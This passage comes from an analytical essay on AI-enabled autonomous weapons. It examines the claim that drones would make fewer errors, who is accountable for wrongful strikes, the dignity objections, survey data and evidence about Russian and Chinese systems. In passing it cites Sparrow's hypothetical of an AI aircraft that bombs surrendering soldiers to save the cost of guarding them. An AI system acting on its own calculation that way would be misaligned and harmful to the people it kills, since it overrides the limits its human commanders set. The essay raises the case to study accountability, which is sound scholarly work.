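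Human errors aren't fully independent either. The file on the Minab school would have misled any crew that trusted it, and the Patriot batteries of 2003 all used the same overly broad criteria. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former American official, told O'Connor that design flaws can easily cause outsized problems because software now does so much of the conversion of intelligence into recommended targets. Albergotti argues that automation lets an army strike more often, so it could kill more people by mistake even with a lower error rate per strike.

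Shared software also lets engineers correct a fault in every drone after one bad strike, whereas an army can't make all its soldiers learn from one soldier's mistake. This only works if somebody finds out about the first mistake in time, and Lewis thinks the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results after a strike. If communications are down, the army may be unable to recall the other drones even after it discovers the fault. It could limit the damage by introducing new software in a few drones first, or by using recognition software from two independent suppliers and requiring the two programs to agree.

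### A trial that would settle the claim

In his Engelsberg Ideas essay, Omand says that fewer errors are "likely" with advanced AI. Testing that claim would require giving people and machines the same decisions and counting the mistakes.

The organisers could stage scenes on a training ground, with actors as soldiers and civilians, and record them with a drone's sensors. Some soldiers would surrender or lie wounded, some civilians would carry tools that look like weapons, and most scenes would contain far more civilians than fighters. Trained operators and the weapon's software would then get the same recordings, intelligence and time limit, and each would decide whether to fire. Since the organisers would know who everyone is, they could count the wrongful attacks exactly.

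The organisers would also have to count the attackers that the people and the machines each failed to stop. A machine that never fires makes no wrongful attacks, so the fair comparison is between people and machines that stop the same share of genuine threats. The scenes should include bad weather, false reports and files that are years out of date. The organisers would need many different kinds of scene to catch faults shared by the whole fleet, because a thousand recordings of one street would show little about how the machines would perform in another town.

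Omand's claim concerns a person with three seconds to decide under fire, and a machine may well outperform that person. This would not justify replacing people in attacks that can wait, where the machine should have to outperform someone who has several minutes to decide or who gets software warnings about possible civilians.

Such a trial would have to be large. If operators attacked wrongly in 2% of scenes and the software in 1%, the organisers would need roughly 2,300 decisions from each side for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The operators would probably do better than soldiers in battle, because recordings are less frightening. The trial could settle only questions with a right answer, such as whether a man had surrendered. It couldn't show whether operators or software judged proportionality better until somebody decided what the right answers were.

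Albergotti compares the debate with the one over self-driving cars, which he says have far fewer fatal accidents than human drivers. Those accident rates can be compared because self-driving cars and human drivers use the same roads, and fatal crashes are recorded. Armies often don't learn whom they have killed, so they lack the records to calculate an error rate for either soldiers or drones.

It is unclear whether anyone has tested machines and people on the same decisions to fire. Omand cites no such test, though armies may have results that they keep secret. The nearest published comparison covers identifying objects rather than deciding whether to attack them, and it favours people. Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, cited by Air Force Times, put Maven's accuracy at roughly 60%, against 84% for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility,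 but people also see less in fog, and software has improved since then.

A defence ministry could start with the task that best suits Omand's argument, by replaying radar tracks of drones, airliners and fishing boats to ships' crews and to the ships' automatic defences. It could then publish how often each would have fired at the wrong target.

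## Who answers for a wrongful strike

Even a weapon that outperformed every human operator in such a trial would sometimes kill the wrong people. Omand argues in his Engelsberg Ideas essay that "the commander who set the weights" is accountable when this happens.

Being accountable can mean several things. Legal liability means that a court can punish someone or make them pay. Moral blame means that the person acted badly and that others are right to resent it. Officers may also have a duty to explain what happened to the relatives of the dead, and governments may owe the public an explanation. If a driver's brakes fail without warning, nobody should blame the driver, but an insurer may have to pay, and the police will want to know what happened. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, complain that debates about AI often leave unclear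 which kind of responsibility is at stake. Omand doesn't say which kind he means, and his answer works better for some kinds than for others.

### The responsibility gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) gave the best-known objection its name. Users who follow an ordinary machine's operating manual know what the machine will do, so they are responsible for the results. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. A machine that keeps learning disrupts this arrangement. In one of Matthias's examples, a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting for half an hour. The manufacturer can reply that the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory.

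Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied a similar argument to war. Sparrow imagines an AI-controlled aircraft that bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because it calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. Nothing has malfunctioned. Combined, the two papers argue as follows:

1. People deserve blame for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had control over what happened.
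2. A machine that learns or chooses for itself will sometimes do things that its makers and users could neither predict nor control.
3. Its makers and users therefore don't deserve blame for those things.
4. The machine doesn't deserve blame either, because it can't suffer and so nobody can punish it.
5. Nobody, then, deserves blame for some of the deaths it causes.
6. It is wrong to fight with a weapon if nobody can justly answer for the deaths it typically causes.

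Matthias identifies the responsibility gap but thinks society can't do without such machines. Sparrow concludes from the gap that armies should not use them. Blycha and colleagues note that the states in the UN weapons convention have affirmed that accountability cannot be transferred to machines. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* questions this, but punishing a drone would give little comfort to a bereaved family.

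The weak step in this argument is inferring that nobody is to blame because the machine's acts are unpredictable. A gunner can't predict where each shell will land, but still answers for firing into a crowded street. Likewise, a commander who knows that most of the people a drone flags in a town are civilians can't escape blame by saying that nobody could have predicted which of them it would kill. Matthias dismisses such statistics because they can't rule out errors. But blame for taking a risk depends on knowing how big the risk was, which a commander can learn from statistics.

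Sparrow accepts the comparison with artillery for existing weapons, and for any future weapon whose autonomy only makes it less predictable. The argument against blaming the commander applies only to a machine that really chooses its own targets. Sparrow compares this machine to a child soldier, who is too independent for the commander to fully control but too immature to bear the blame. Omand says his machines would not be moral agents in any robust sense, so he can hold the commander responsible, as with artillery. An army can also avoid the problem of Matthias's lift by stopping the software from learning after launch.

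A smaller gap in responsibility remains, because even software that has stopped learning may fail on a scene nobody thought to test, though everyone involved took proper care. Such accidents happen with ordinary weapons too, and Sparrow calls them regrettable but inevitable. They would count against autonomous weapons only if they were typical of those weapons. Human decisions also often go unpunished. For example, the Pentagon disciplined no one after the American drone strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021.

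Omand's proposal resembles what Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, call "blank check" responsibility, in which someone of sufficiently high standing agrees in advance to answer for whatever the machine does. This would give the victims' relatives a person to question and that person a strong reason to be careful. But a promise to take the blame doesn't make someone guilty, and a criminal court could not convict on it.

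### What a prosecutor would have to prove

Under Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court, a person is normally guilty only if they acted with "intent and knowledge". For a consequence such as a civilian's death, the person must either mean to cause it or be aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". An honest mistake about the facts is a defence if it means the person lacked the required intent or knowledge. For example, someone who sincerely believed that a bus was a rocket launcher did not intend to attack civilians.

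Crootof (2016) explains in *War Torts* that older war crimes law is somewhat broader because it also covers recklessness, meaning that the person knew of the risk and accepted it. Crootof considers several cases easy under existing law, including a programmer who deliberately makes a weapon attack civilians and an officer who recklessly sends a weapon into a city when it can't tell targets apart. The hard case is a weapon that commits a serious violation although no human acted intentionally or recklessly. Crootof concludes that nobody is or should be criminally liable in that case.

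Omand's commander might seem to fall under command responsibility, the doctrine that makes commanders liable for crimes their subordinates commit. Article 28 requires a prosecutor to prove three things:

- forces under the commander's effective control committed a crime
- the commander knew that they were committing or about to commit it, or should have known in the circumstances
- the commander failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress it, or to refer it for investigation

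Command responsibility doesn't fit a drone well. As Crootof points out, a machine has no intentions, so it commits no crime for which a commander could share the guilt. The commander also can't punish the machine and may be unable to stop it.

It is hardest to prove that a commander knew of a drone's mistake when the drone acts quickly. Suppose a drone spots a vehicle, mislabels it and fires within two seconds. Before the explosion, the commander knows only that the drone is on patrol and that drones of this type sometimes make mistakes. Writing about cyber weapons in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026) note that a system operating at machine speed may produce no warning before the harm is done.

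A general awareness of risk may not be enough to hold a commander responsible. In the 2004 case of the Croatian commander Tihomir Blaškić, appeal judges at the Yugoslavia tribunal held that "the knowledge of any kind of risk, however low, does not suffice". A commander needed information that gave notice of actual offences. The International Criminal Court's phrase "should have known" is broader, so a prosecutor there would have a better chance. The prosecutor would still have to show that the drone's act was a crime.

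A commander's legal position changes after the first wrongful strike. Human Rights Watch has asked whether one robot's unlawful act would put commanders on notice about every robot of the same make. It probably should if the drones run identical software, because they share the same software faults. A commander who learned of the fault and launched another drone into similar conditions could then be directly liable for recklessness, even if the doctrine of command responsibility did not apply.

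Some lawyers would close the gap by making it a war crime to deploy an autonomous weapon negligently. Crootof objects that accidental killing is so common in war that every commander would be a war criminal by this standard. It would also be hard to justify prosecuting carelessness with a drone but not with a howitzer. These objections are persuasive about war crimes, which carry a special stigma, but armies can punish carelessness in other ways. In Britain, the Armed Forces Act 2006 already makes it an offence for service personnel to perform a duty negligently. Such a charge would be much more fitting than a trial in The Hague for an officer who approved a drone's settings without reading the test results.

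### A misread vehicle

Suppose a colonel is preparing drones to hunt for rocket launchers along a country road. The contractor that built the drones recommends a set of weights, and the colonel approves them. That night a farm lorry comes down the road carrying six people and irrigation pipes. The heat camera's picture is poor, and the software labels the lorry a rocket launcher. A drone fires, killing all six people.

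The people involved knew and controlled different things:

| Who | What they knew | What they controlled |
|---|---|---|
| The colonel | A summary of the tests and the recommended weights | The area, the hours, the weights and the decision to launch |
| The contractor's engineers | The detailed test results | The training pictures and what went into the summary |
| The military lawyer who reviewed the drone | The documents supplied and the planned use | The conditions attached to approval |
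| The operator | The drone's position, until the enemy jammed the link | Recalling the drone, also until then |
| The defence ministry | What it had required in the contract | How much testing to demand and whether to buy |

Omand would hold the colonel responsible for setting the weights, but the weight on civilian deaths had no effect here. Suppose destroying a launcher is worth 10 points and each expected civilian death subtracts 2. The software detected a launcher and no civilians, so the score was 10 − (2 × 0) = 10, and the drone fired. If the colonel had subtracted 2,000 points for each death, the score would still have been 10.

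It matters far more who knew about the fault. If the engineers had seen the software mistake pipes for rockets in tests and left this out of the summary, most of the moral blame is theirs. The colonel made an honest mistake. But a war crimes court would struggle to convict the engineers, because they did not know that civilians would die on that road. The International Criminal Court can't try the company, because it tries only people. Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro (2026), in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*, warn that AI may create this kind of gap between legal and moral responsibility. A civil claim might have a better chance. Under a 1988 Supreme Court ruling, American military contractors that follow government specifications are often immune from such claims, but not if they hid a danger they knew about.

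If the summary did mention pipes and the colonel still sent the drones into farming country, Omand's answer is right, although the colonel's guilt comes from choosing that area, not from the weights. Even then, Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) stresses that a conviction requires proof of intent, knowledge or recklessness as well as causation, and that this state of mind is especially hard to prove when a machine misinterprets its sensors.

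Most likely, nobody tested the software on farm vehicles. The engineers followed the contract, and the ministry hadn't thought to require such a test. The lawyer reviewed the documents supplied, and the colonel trusted the lawyer. Each was perhaps a little careless, but none was reckless. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands, and Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that bureaucracies and companies had it long before AI.

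In such cases the blame tends to fall on whoever was closest to the machine. Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a report mainly about civilian drone swarms, uses the researcher Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame for a whole system's failure, as a car's front end absorbs a crash. A rule that the commander always answers could turn the colonel into one, which would benefit the contractor and the ministry. Longo would match each person's responsibility to their actual ability and authority. The engineers would then answer for their tests, the ministry for what it required, and the colonel for the road and the hours.

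Omand's answer does work if the mistake is in the weights. Suppose the vehicle really was a launcher, the software correctly expected six civilian deaths beside it, and the colonel had approved a weight of only half a point per death. The score would be 10 − (0.5 × 6) = 7, and the drone would fire. The colonel would have accepted six deaths for one launcher in advance and on the record, and a court could ask whether a reasonable commander would have done so.

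### Making the state pay

Even if no individual is guilty, the state may be responsible. Under Article 4 of the UN's articles on state responsibility, whatever an organ of the state does counts as an act of the state. Malik and colleagues argue that this rule covers strikes by a system that a military command fields, so nobody has to prove who controlled the particular strike. The Rome Statute's provisions on individual responsibility also leave states' responsibility intact.

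However, the state owes reparation only if the strike broke the law. If everyone took feasible precautions and the drone still mistook a lorry for a launcher, the strike may have been lawful. In that case the farm workers' families would have no claim under international law, although the army might offer them money voluntarily.

Crootof's remedy is a new category of "war torts". A tort is a civil wrong, such as careless driving, for which a court orders compensation rather than punishment. A state would have to pay for serious violations of the law of war by its autonomous weapons, even if no person had acted intentionally or recklessly. Prosecutors could still charge anyone who had. In a later article, *War Torts*, Crootof (2022) noted that nobody is liable for unintended harm from lawful attacks, however many civilians suffer, and proposed a wider system. This would help the families in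 the lorry more, because they would not have to prove that the strike was unlawful.

*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) offers treaty wording for a related rule, though only for cyber weapons. A state that authorises such a system would be responsible for harm it causes within the limits of the authorisation, even if no human helped choose the target. To avoid responsibility, the state would have to show both that human control exceeded a set score at deployment and that the system acted outside its programmed limits. If the same wording covered drones, the state would have to pay for the lorry, because the drone attacked in the permitted area at a permitted hour.

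State liability would give the defence ministry a financial reason to test drones on farm vehicles. It would also spare the families having to work out which engineer or officer was at fault. But a rich state might treat the payments as a running cost. Compensation also can't do everything that punishment does. Human Rights Watch (2015) argues that punishing individuals deters others, gives victims the satisfaction of seeing a guilty person condemned, and helps avoid collective blame.

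Also, no court would reliably hear such claims. Iran took the United States to the International Court of Justice over the airliner that the USS Vincennes shot down in 1988. The two countries settled in 1996, and the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the Iranian victims' families without admitting liability. The families had waited more than seven years, even with a government willing to sue on their behalf.

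### What a log can show

Omand says that logs make moral accountability "traceable". For the lorry, a good log would hold the thermal image, the label, the estimate of no civilians, the weights and the score. Investigators could see that nobody had tampered with the weights and that the arithmetic was right, so the fault must lie in the recognition. They could then rerun the same software on the image with the pipes edited out. If the label changed, that would be good evidence that the pipes caused the mistake. Omand is right that a log can greatly help an inquiry, since no one can rerun a soldier's decision this way.

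But a log that records that the colonel counted a death as half a point can't show whether that weight was defensible. It also can't fully explain the output of a trained model, whose values nobody can read directly. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, point out that developers may retrain a model before anyone has finished reviewing the previous version. If a system can rewrite its own program during operation, nobody can be certain afterwards which code was running. An army could forbid such changes and store a copy of every version it uses.

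Relying on logs also poses practical problems. A drone that explodes on its target destroys any log it carries, and it can't send a copy home if the enemy is jamming its link, as Omand expects. In a swarm, each drone's log may not explain what the drones did together.

Omand replies that human decisions under fire leave even less to inspect. This is largely true of what goes on in a soldier's head. Memories of combat are unreliable, and a soldier facing a court has reason to give a more favourable account. But soldiers can answer questions and admit that they were wrong. This matters for the duty to explain, because Sparrow thinks grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and what that person's reasons were. They learn very little from being told that the software gave the lorry a score of 10, unless a person can explain why the army relied on the software.

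Omand has a good case for logging, but an army can get most of its benefits without autonomous weapons. The Vincennes's computers recorded the data its crew saw, so investigators could show that the crew had misread it. Any weapon with a human in the loop could likewise log what was on the operator's screen and how long the operator looked at it.

### Who gets to read the records

Omand says that logging makes decisions "challengeable", but he doesn't say in his essay who may see the log. Malik and colleagues argue that a state could keep every record needed to assign legal responsibility and still show none of them to its parliament or public. The Pentagon has not published its inquiry into the Minab school strike, a recent example of how little the public may learn. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn that AI also moves discretion from officials to technical experts, often in outside companies,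 whose work is harder for the public to scrutinise. The weights that the colonel's contractor recommended could be both a trade secret and a military secret.

Malik and colleagues propose that governments be given 72 hours after authorising an autonomous cyber weapon for an attack that could affect civilian infrastructure to notify a parliamentary committee cleared to see secrets. The notice would identify the targets and foreseeable side effects, and confirm that someone had assessed proportionality. Committee members could question the reviewers in private, because keeping up a false story under questioning is harder than writing a misleading summary. The committee would then publish a finding with the secrets removed.

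The obstacle is that committees with access to secrets often cannot legally examine current operations. Malik and colleagues compared the rules in Britain, the United States, India, Germany, France and Australia, and found that at most the American committees could lawfully receive such a notice today, and only for intelligence operations. Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee may examine a particular operation only if it and the prime minister agree that the operation is no longer under way, so the prime minister can block scrutiny of the government's own decision. Australian law rules out scrutiny of particular operations entirely. The comparison rests mainly on the researchers' own reading of the statutes, though three separate runs of a language model reached the same count.

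Malik and colleagues regard Canada's law as the best starting point. A Canadian minister can delay a review of a current operation if the review would be harmful, but must give reasons, and the delay ends when the operation does. A similar rule could work for drones if it also covered defensive systems. Malik and colleagues exempt these, which would leave out the warship in Omand's own example. A ship's automatic defences can shoot down an airliner, so it would make more sense to require notice of their settings before the ship sails and a report after any wrongful shot.

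## The objection that no machine should decide to kill

Some critics would want AI-powered drones banned even if the drones made half as many wrongful attacks as soldiers do and a commander or a government answered for each one. They object to a machine deciding to kill anyone, including enemy soldiers who are lawful targets.

The South African lawyer Christof Heyns raised this objection in a 2013 report to the UN Human Rights Council, when he was the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions. He asked readers to assume that autonomous weapons could obey the law of war and would save lives on average, and then asked whether it might still be "inherently wrong to let autonomous machines decide who and when to kill". If so, he argued, no level of technical competence could justify using them.

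Izumi Nakamitsu, the head of the UN's disarmament office, has since said that the Secretary-General finds it "morally repugnant" for machines with "fully delegated power" to decide to take a human life, and that international law should ban this. Lennon reports her remarks in *As AI evolves, pressure mounts to regulate ‘killer robots’*. The position does not bind the UN's member states. Omand could reply that he doesn't propose full delegation, since commanders would set the weights and limits.

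Human Rights Watch bases its case on dignity, the inherent worth of every person. It argues that machines, because they are not alive, would kill without the "uniquely human capacity to understand or respect" the value of a life. This combines a claim about what victims are owed with one about what killers must understand, and someone could accept either and reject the other.

### What the victim is owed

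Heyns (2017) gives a full version of the dignity argument. He argues that a soldier whom the enemy may lawfully kill still has a right to dignity, and that an autonomous weapon violates it by treating the soldier as an object to destroy. An algorithm reduces its targets to "the 0's and 1's of the digital code". The people targeted can't appeal to the enemy's humanity, or even hope that it will save them.

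Heyns argues that an attack normally has to pass two tests. It must be legal, and a human must also think it warranted in that case. Autonomous weapons remove the second test. To show what would be lost, Heyns cites Franz Stigler, a German fighter pilot who found a damaged Allied bomber in December 1943 and escorted it to safety, although shooting it down would have qualified him for a Knight's Cross.

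Programmers could restore some of this mercy. A commander could set a rule of engagement stricter than the law, ordering drones to spare any aircraft too damaged to fight. But nobody can list in advance every situation in which a decent person would hold fire. People also bring cruelty to war, as Heyns acknowledges. The argument from mercy therefore depends on how soldiers and machines actually behave, and on whether removing people would cause more deaths than it prevented.

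Some philosophers doubt that dignity is the right concept. Sharkey (2018), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, describes the objections of Dieter Birnbacher, who ties dignity to a short list of individual rights, such as the right not to suffer severe humiliation. Birnbacher denies that a weapon humiliates people merely by being autonomous, but he thinks such weapons could violate civilians' dignity by making them live in dread of an unpredictable attacker. Missiles and piloted drones can cause the same dread, however. Sharkey supports a ban but concludes that autonomous weapons are not the only weapons that offend dignity, and that campaigners should not rely on this argument alone.

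### A shell, a mine and a frightened soldier

A gunner who fires a shell at a map reference 20 kilometres away knows the people there only as coordinates, and they can't plead for their lives. If this violates their dignity, artillery has done so for more than a century. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026), from DKI APCSS, a US defence institute in Hawaii, similarly calls much of the ethical anxiety about military AI "misplaced", because long-range artillery, strategic bombing and standoff weapons had already separated killers from their victims.

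Heyns could answer that the gunner, unlike a machine, chose to fire at that place and at that moment. This is a real difference between the shell and a drone that roams a city for a week, but a much smaller one if a commander sends the drone to a valley just after confirming that only enemy troops are there. Heyns largely accepts this. He says that people who send a weapon to an area without civilians have made the important judgements themselves, from a "wider loop", and that human deliberation need not cover "every individual release of force".

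Landmines seem to support Heyns's argument better. Nobody decides to kill the particular person who steps on a mine, and most states have banned anti-personnel mines under a 1997 treaty. In his 2013 report, Heyns gives machines' lack of morality as one reason for that ban. The treaty's wording supports him somewhat, since it bans mines that a person sets off by approaching or touching them but allows those that a soldier detonates on command. But it also allows anti-vehicle mines, which kill a vehicle's crew without anyone deciding to do so at the time. A ban based on concern for victims' dignity would have covered those mines too. The ban makes more sense as a response to the harm that mines did to civilians, often years after a war had ended.

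Heyns himself supplies the hardest example for the dignity argument. A soldier meets a stranger who may or may not be a combatant and, out of fear, shoots immediately. A ground robot could move closer and fire only if the stranger fired first. If the stranger is a shepherd, the robot has saved a life, and banning it to protect the shepherd's dignity would mean that the soldier kills the shepherd. Heyns replies that saving more lives does not settle the matter because the right to life protects a dignified life and not mere survival, but the shepherd would probably disagree.

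Still, the example is a better argument for robots than for autonomy. The robot can wait because nobody is inside it, and so can a remotely controlled one. Autonomy saves the shepherd only if something such as jamming makes remote control impossible and the army would otherwise have sent a frightened soldier.

These examples refute the claim that death by algorithm wrongs the victim in a way that other deaths in war do not. They don't refute the narrower claim that someone must consider the particular attack before people die in it. The gunner and the commander who checks the valley can meet that requirement, but someone who releases a drone to hunt through a city for a week cannot.

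### Whether the killer must understand death

In his 2013 report Heyns also wrote that machines "lack morality and mortality" and should therefore not have power over human life. This argument is about the killer, and it would apply even if the victim never knew what had fired:

1. A decision to kill is legitimate only if whoever makes it understands what a death means and can take responsibility for it.
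2. A machine can do neither.
3. A machine's decision to kill is therefore never legitimate, even if the target is lawful.

Omand more or less accepts the second premise, since he doesn't claim that machines can be moral agents, and Sharkey doubts that they ever will be. The first premise is more doubtful. Some soldiers feel nothing about the people they kill, and Heyns admits that some humans lack a sense of what a life is worth, but that doesn't make their attacks on lawful targets illegal. A defender of the premise could say that even a callous soldier can understand the killing and answer for it afterwards. But then the objection depends mostly on responsibility, and a commander can take responsibility for a machine's attack too.

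Heyns adopts a better version of the objection from the philosopher Peter Asaro. Asaro argues that people have no authority to use lethal force without applying their minds to it, so they can't delegate such authority to a machine. UN News' *UN human rights expert urges global pause in creation of robots* quotes Heyns's more dramatic summary: "War without reflection is mechanical slaughter." Asaro's argument would hold whatever went on inside the machine.

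Asaro thinks the law of war already implies this limit, because its rules rely on the people fighting to interpret them. He may be right, but the treaties don't spell out the limit, and he wants states to add it.

### Reasoning that people encoded in advance

In his Engelsberg Ideas essay, Omand replies that a machine would only apply moral reasoning that humans had "encoded in advance". Kate Conroy, who proposed the advance control directive under the name Devitt, takes a similar view. In *Spotlight Panel on Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Conroy (2024) told a Red Cross conference that these weapons are "extensions of human will" and that, if they are monstrous, "then it is us who are the monsters".

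Treating the drone as a tool is a good answer to the complaint that a machine which can't understand death is making the decision. On this view, the commander, who does understand death, does the killing. The answer is weaker if the drone's values came from training, because people can't be sure what reasoning they have encoded in it.

It also doesn't show that the commander ever considered this particular killing. Heyns compares autonomous weapons to a mandatory death penalty, under which judges must pass a death sentence on everyone who meets certain criteria. The legislators who wrote the law were moral agents who may have debated it for months, and they too encoded their moral reasoning in advance. Yet such laws are widely seen as violating the right to life because they stop judges from considering the individual case. Omand's commander is in much the same position as those legislators.

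The comparison has limits because a convicted prisoner is already in custody and the judge has time to think, whereas a ship's crew may have only seconds. The law of war also lets soldiers attack enemy combatants because of their status, without asking what each one deserves. The comparison is therefore a stronger objection to letting machines decide on planned attacks on people than to letting them decide in last-ditch defence, where Omand's argument from speed is also strongest.

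Omand's own account of good decisions also gives his critics an argument. He writes that too much analysis loses people's support, because "People will not risk their lives for impersonal calculations and spreadsheets." A critic could ask why anyone should be killed because of such calculations. Omand would probably reply that the commander's feelings and values went into the weights. That is plausible if the commander had a specific operation in mind, as Conroy's directive would require, such as an attack in one valley that night, but much less plausible if the commander set general-purpose weights in an office months earlier.

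### What the Martens Clause adds

Omand's 2014 commission also relied on the Martens Clause, which first appeared in the Hague Convention of 1899. Where no treaty rule applies, the clause's modern version in Article 1 of Additional Protocol I protects civilians and combatants under established custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". Critics think the clause covers autonomous weapons because the treaties have rules about whom forces may attack but don't explicitly address whether a machine may choose whom to attack.

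The notion of "humanity" is vague, and Chengeta notes in *Dignity, Ubuntu, Humanity and autonomous weapon systems (AWS) debate* that some scholars want to leave it out of the debate for this reason. Chengeta defends the notion by pointing to its equivalent in human rights law, humanitarian law and criminal law, and by drawing on ubuntu, an African idea of humanity that Chengeta traces to precolonial Zimbabwe. Vagueness alone is a poor reason to ignore a legal standard, since armies have to avoid "excessive" civilian harm even though the law doesn't define the term.

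The clause's legal force on its own is less clear. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice called it "an effective means of addressing the rapid evolution of military technology". Yet the court did not find nuclear weapons unlawful in every circumstance. Britain had argued that the clause could not make a weapon illegal on its own, and that the judges would need to find a rule of customary law. If Britain was right, public disgust at autonomous weapons could change the law only by changing what states do and what they believe the law requires. Some lawyers give the clause more independent force, but no international court has used it alone to ban a weapon.

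### A survey in nine countries

The reference to public conscience makes it worth asking what the public thinks. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, report a survey that the polling company Ipsos ran online from 28 January to 2 March 2026, with 1,000 adults in each of nine countries. Respondents rated three statements of principle from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree):

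- Machines should never make life-and-death decisions "without human control".
- Autonomous weapons "violate fundamental ethical norms".
- Using lethal autonomous weapons is "morally unacceptable".

Respondents also rated how appropriate six military uses of AI were, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). One was an AI-controlled defence system that "automatically detects and destroys enemy units on the battlefield without human intervention". The table gives the average ratings for two of the statements and for this system.

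| Country | Machines should never decide | Lethal autonomous weapons are unacceptable | Autonomous defence system is appropriate |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 6.13 | 5.52 | 3.89 |
| Germany | 6.17 | 5.65 | 4.15 |
| Finland | 6.12 | 5.43 | 4.22 |
| United States | 6.05 | 5.15 | 4.31 |
| France | 6.12 | 5.39 | 4.42 |
| Italy | 6.14 | 5.73 | 4.65 |
| Spain | 6.09 | 5.71 | 4.87 |
| China | 5.49 | 4.98 | 4.98 |
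| Taiwan | 5.71 | 5.36 | 5.06 |

People in all nine countries strongly endorsed the principle that machines should never decide about life and death. The autonomous defence system was the least popular of the six uses in every country, but its average rating fell below the midpoint of 4 only in Britain. Many people must therefore have endorsed the principle while also finding a system that does something similar fairly acceptable.

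The wording may explain part of this. The principle rules out machines that act without human "control", while the defence system acts without human "intervention". Someone who thinks a commander's limits count as control, as Omand roughly does, could consistently accept both. The item also describes a defence system, and the "enemy units" it destroys could be empty drones. A question about a machine that hunts people in a town would probably have received much less support. Survey respondents also tend to agree with statements they read, and agreeing with any of the three statements counted as opposition.

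Jungherr and colleagues also found that people with stronger objections of principle were less favourable to the defence system, but a belief that AI benefits society predicted views of it about four times as strongly. Objections of principle were almost unrelated to overall support for the six uses, which included analysing satellite images and planning evacuation routes.

The share of people who said they could not assess any of the six uses ranged from 6.6% in China to 28.5% in France. Those who gave no answer on any of the six tended to object more strongly to lethal autonomy, so the averages in the last column may overstate support. The nine countries did not include Ukraine, Russia or Israel. The survey ended two days after the strike on the school in Minab, too soon to show any lasting effect on opinion.

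This is good evidence that unease about autonomous killing extends well beyond campaigners, and a diplomat who invokes the public conscience can fairly cite it. But it can't establish that the public conscience demands a ban, because people's answers depend so much on what the machine is doing and what counts as control. No survey could prove that such weapons are wrong, either. As Sharkey points out, people accepted slavery for much of history even though it was an affront to dignity.

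### Whether lawful weapons are the right goal

Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, thinks Omand's approach starts from the wrong question. In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (Ethics & International Affairs, September 2026), Schwarz argues that debates about "responsible AI" now focus on making instruments of violence comply with the law, when they should focus on whether current choices are likely to lead to a more violent future. Schwarz was blunter in a 2025 essay, *On the new demise of ethics*, writing that in armed forces built around AI, "ethics has taken a leave of absence".

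Schwarz sees responsibility as a relation between people. The word comes from the Latin for pledging something in return, and it implies that those who use force must answer to everyone affected and regard them as humans, not "datapoints". An army could meet every legal requirement for a new drone without anyone thinking about these people.

This criticism fits Omand's essay well, since he takes his moral principles mostly from the law of war. His code would cover whether a drone may strike a particular target, but not whether the war is worth fighting or whether the army should own such drones.

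Omand could reply that refusing to work on lawful weapons would not make the existing ones disappear. The Russian drone that killed three people at a filling station in Zaporizhzhia apparently had no code to protect bystanders, and better limits might save people in later attacks. That is a strong reason to keep asking the legal question, but Schwarz's question still matters. More careful attacks can kill more people in total if armies carry out far more of them. Sharkey notes a related fear that governments will go to war more readily if they have fewer dead soldiers of their own to account for. A moral code inside the drone can't prevent either outcome, since both depend on how often governments decide to use such weapons.

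## Rival states and the prospects for a treaty

Governments decide whether to field autonomous weapons partly based on what their enemies have. Omand's sixth premise is that Russia and China already field weapons with no human in the loop, and that a treaty banning them is unrealistic. In his Engelsberg Ideas essay, he writes that the two countries "have already fielded" such weapons, but a few paragraphs later he writes that they "have embarked on programmes to develop and field" them. The later wording is much easier to support, because a programme can fail or produce a weapon that still needs an operator.

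### What Russia and China have fielded

Omand's stronger claim is true but unremarkable if autonomous weapons are defined broadly. Russian and Chinese warships carry guns that can fire at incoming missiles automatically, much as Phalanx does. In Ukraine, Russia has used the POM-3, a landmine that senses footsteps through the ground and explodes without a human operator. China bought the Harpy from Israel in the 1990s and later displayed a similar weapon of its own. The Harpy circles until it detects an enemy radar, then dives at it without further approval. None of these weapons needs modern AI, and Western forces have long had automatic weapons too.

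Russia and China would need newer weapons to create the dilemma Omand describes, such as drones that search an area, choose among possible targets and attack. The evidence on Russia is fairly good, though it comes mainly from Ukraine. Ukrainian military intelligence said in June 2025 that Russia was using a drone, the V2U, that could search for and select targets by itself. The best-documented combat use is the July 2026 attack in Zaporizhzhia, in which a Molniya drone killed three people, though Russia may still have been testing such drones.

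With many drones on both sides, a pilot picks the target on a screen, and software steers the drone over the last stretch in case jamming cuts the link. Counting these drones as autonomous weapons would greatly exaggerate how common such weapons are, because a person has chosen the target.

There is much less public evidence on China. In 2019 Mark Esper, then the US defence secretary, said that Chinese manufacturers were selling drones advertised as capable of fully autonomous lethal strikes. His claim about advertising did not show that China's own forces had such drones or that the drones worked. In 2020 a Chinese state-owned company released a video of a lorry launching a swarm of drones, but launch footage can't show who would choose their targets.

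Omand's claim is reasonable for Russia but unproven for China. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so investigators have no wreckage like that in Zaporizhzhia to examine. Omand may know more than he can publish, but no public evidence shows that China has fielded a drone that hunts people or vehicles without approval.

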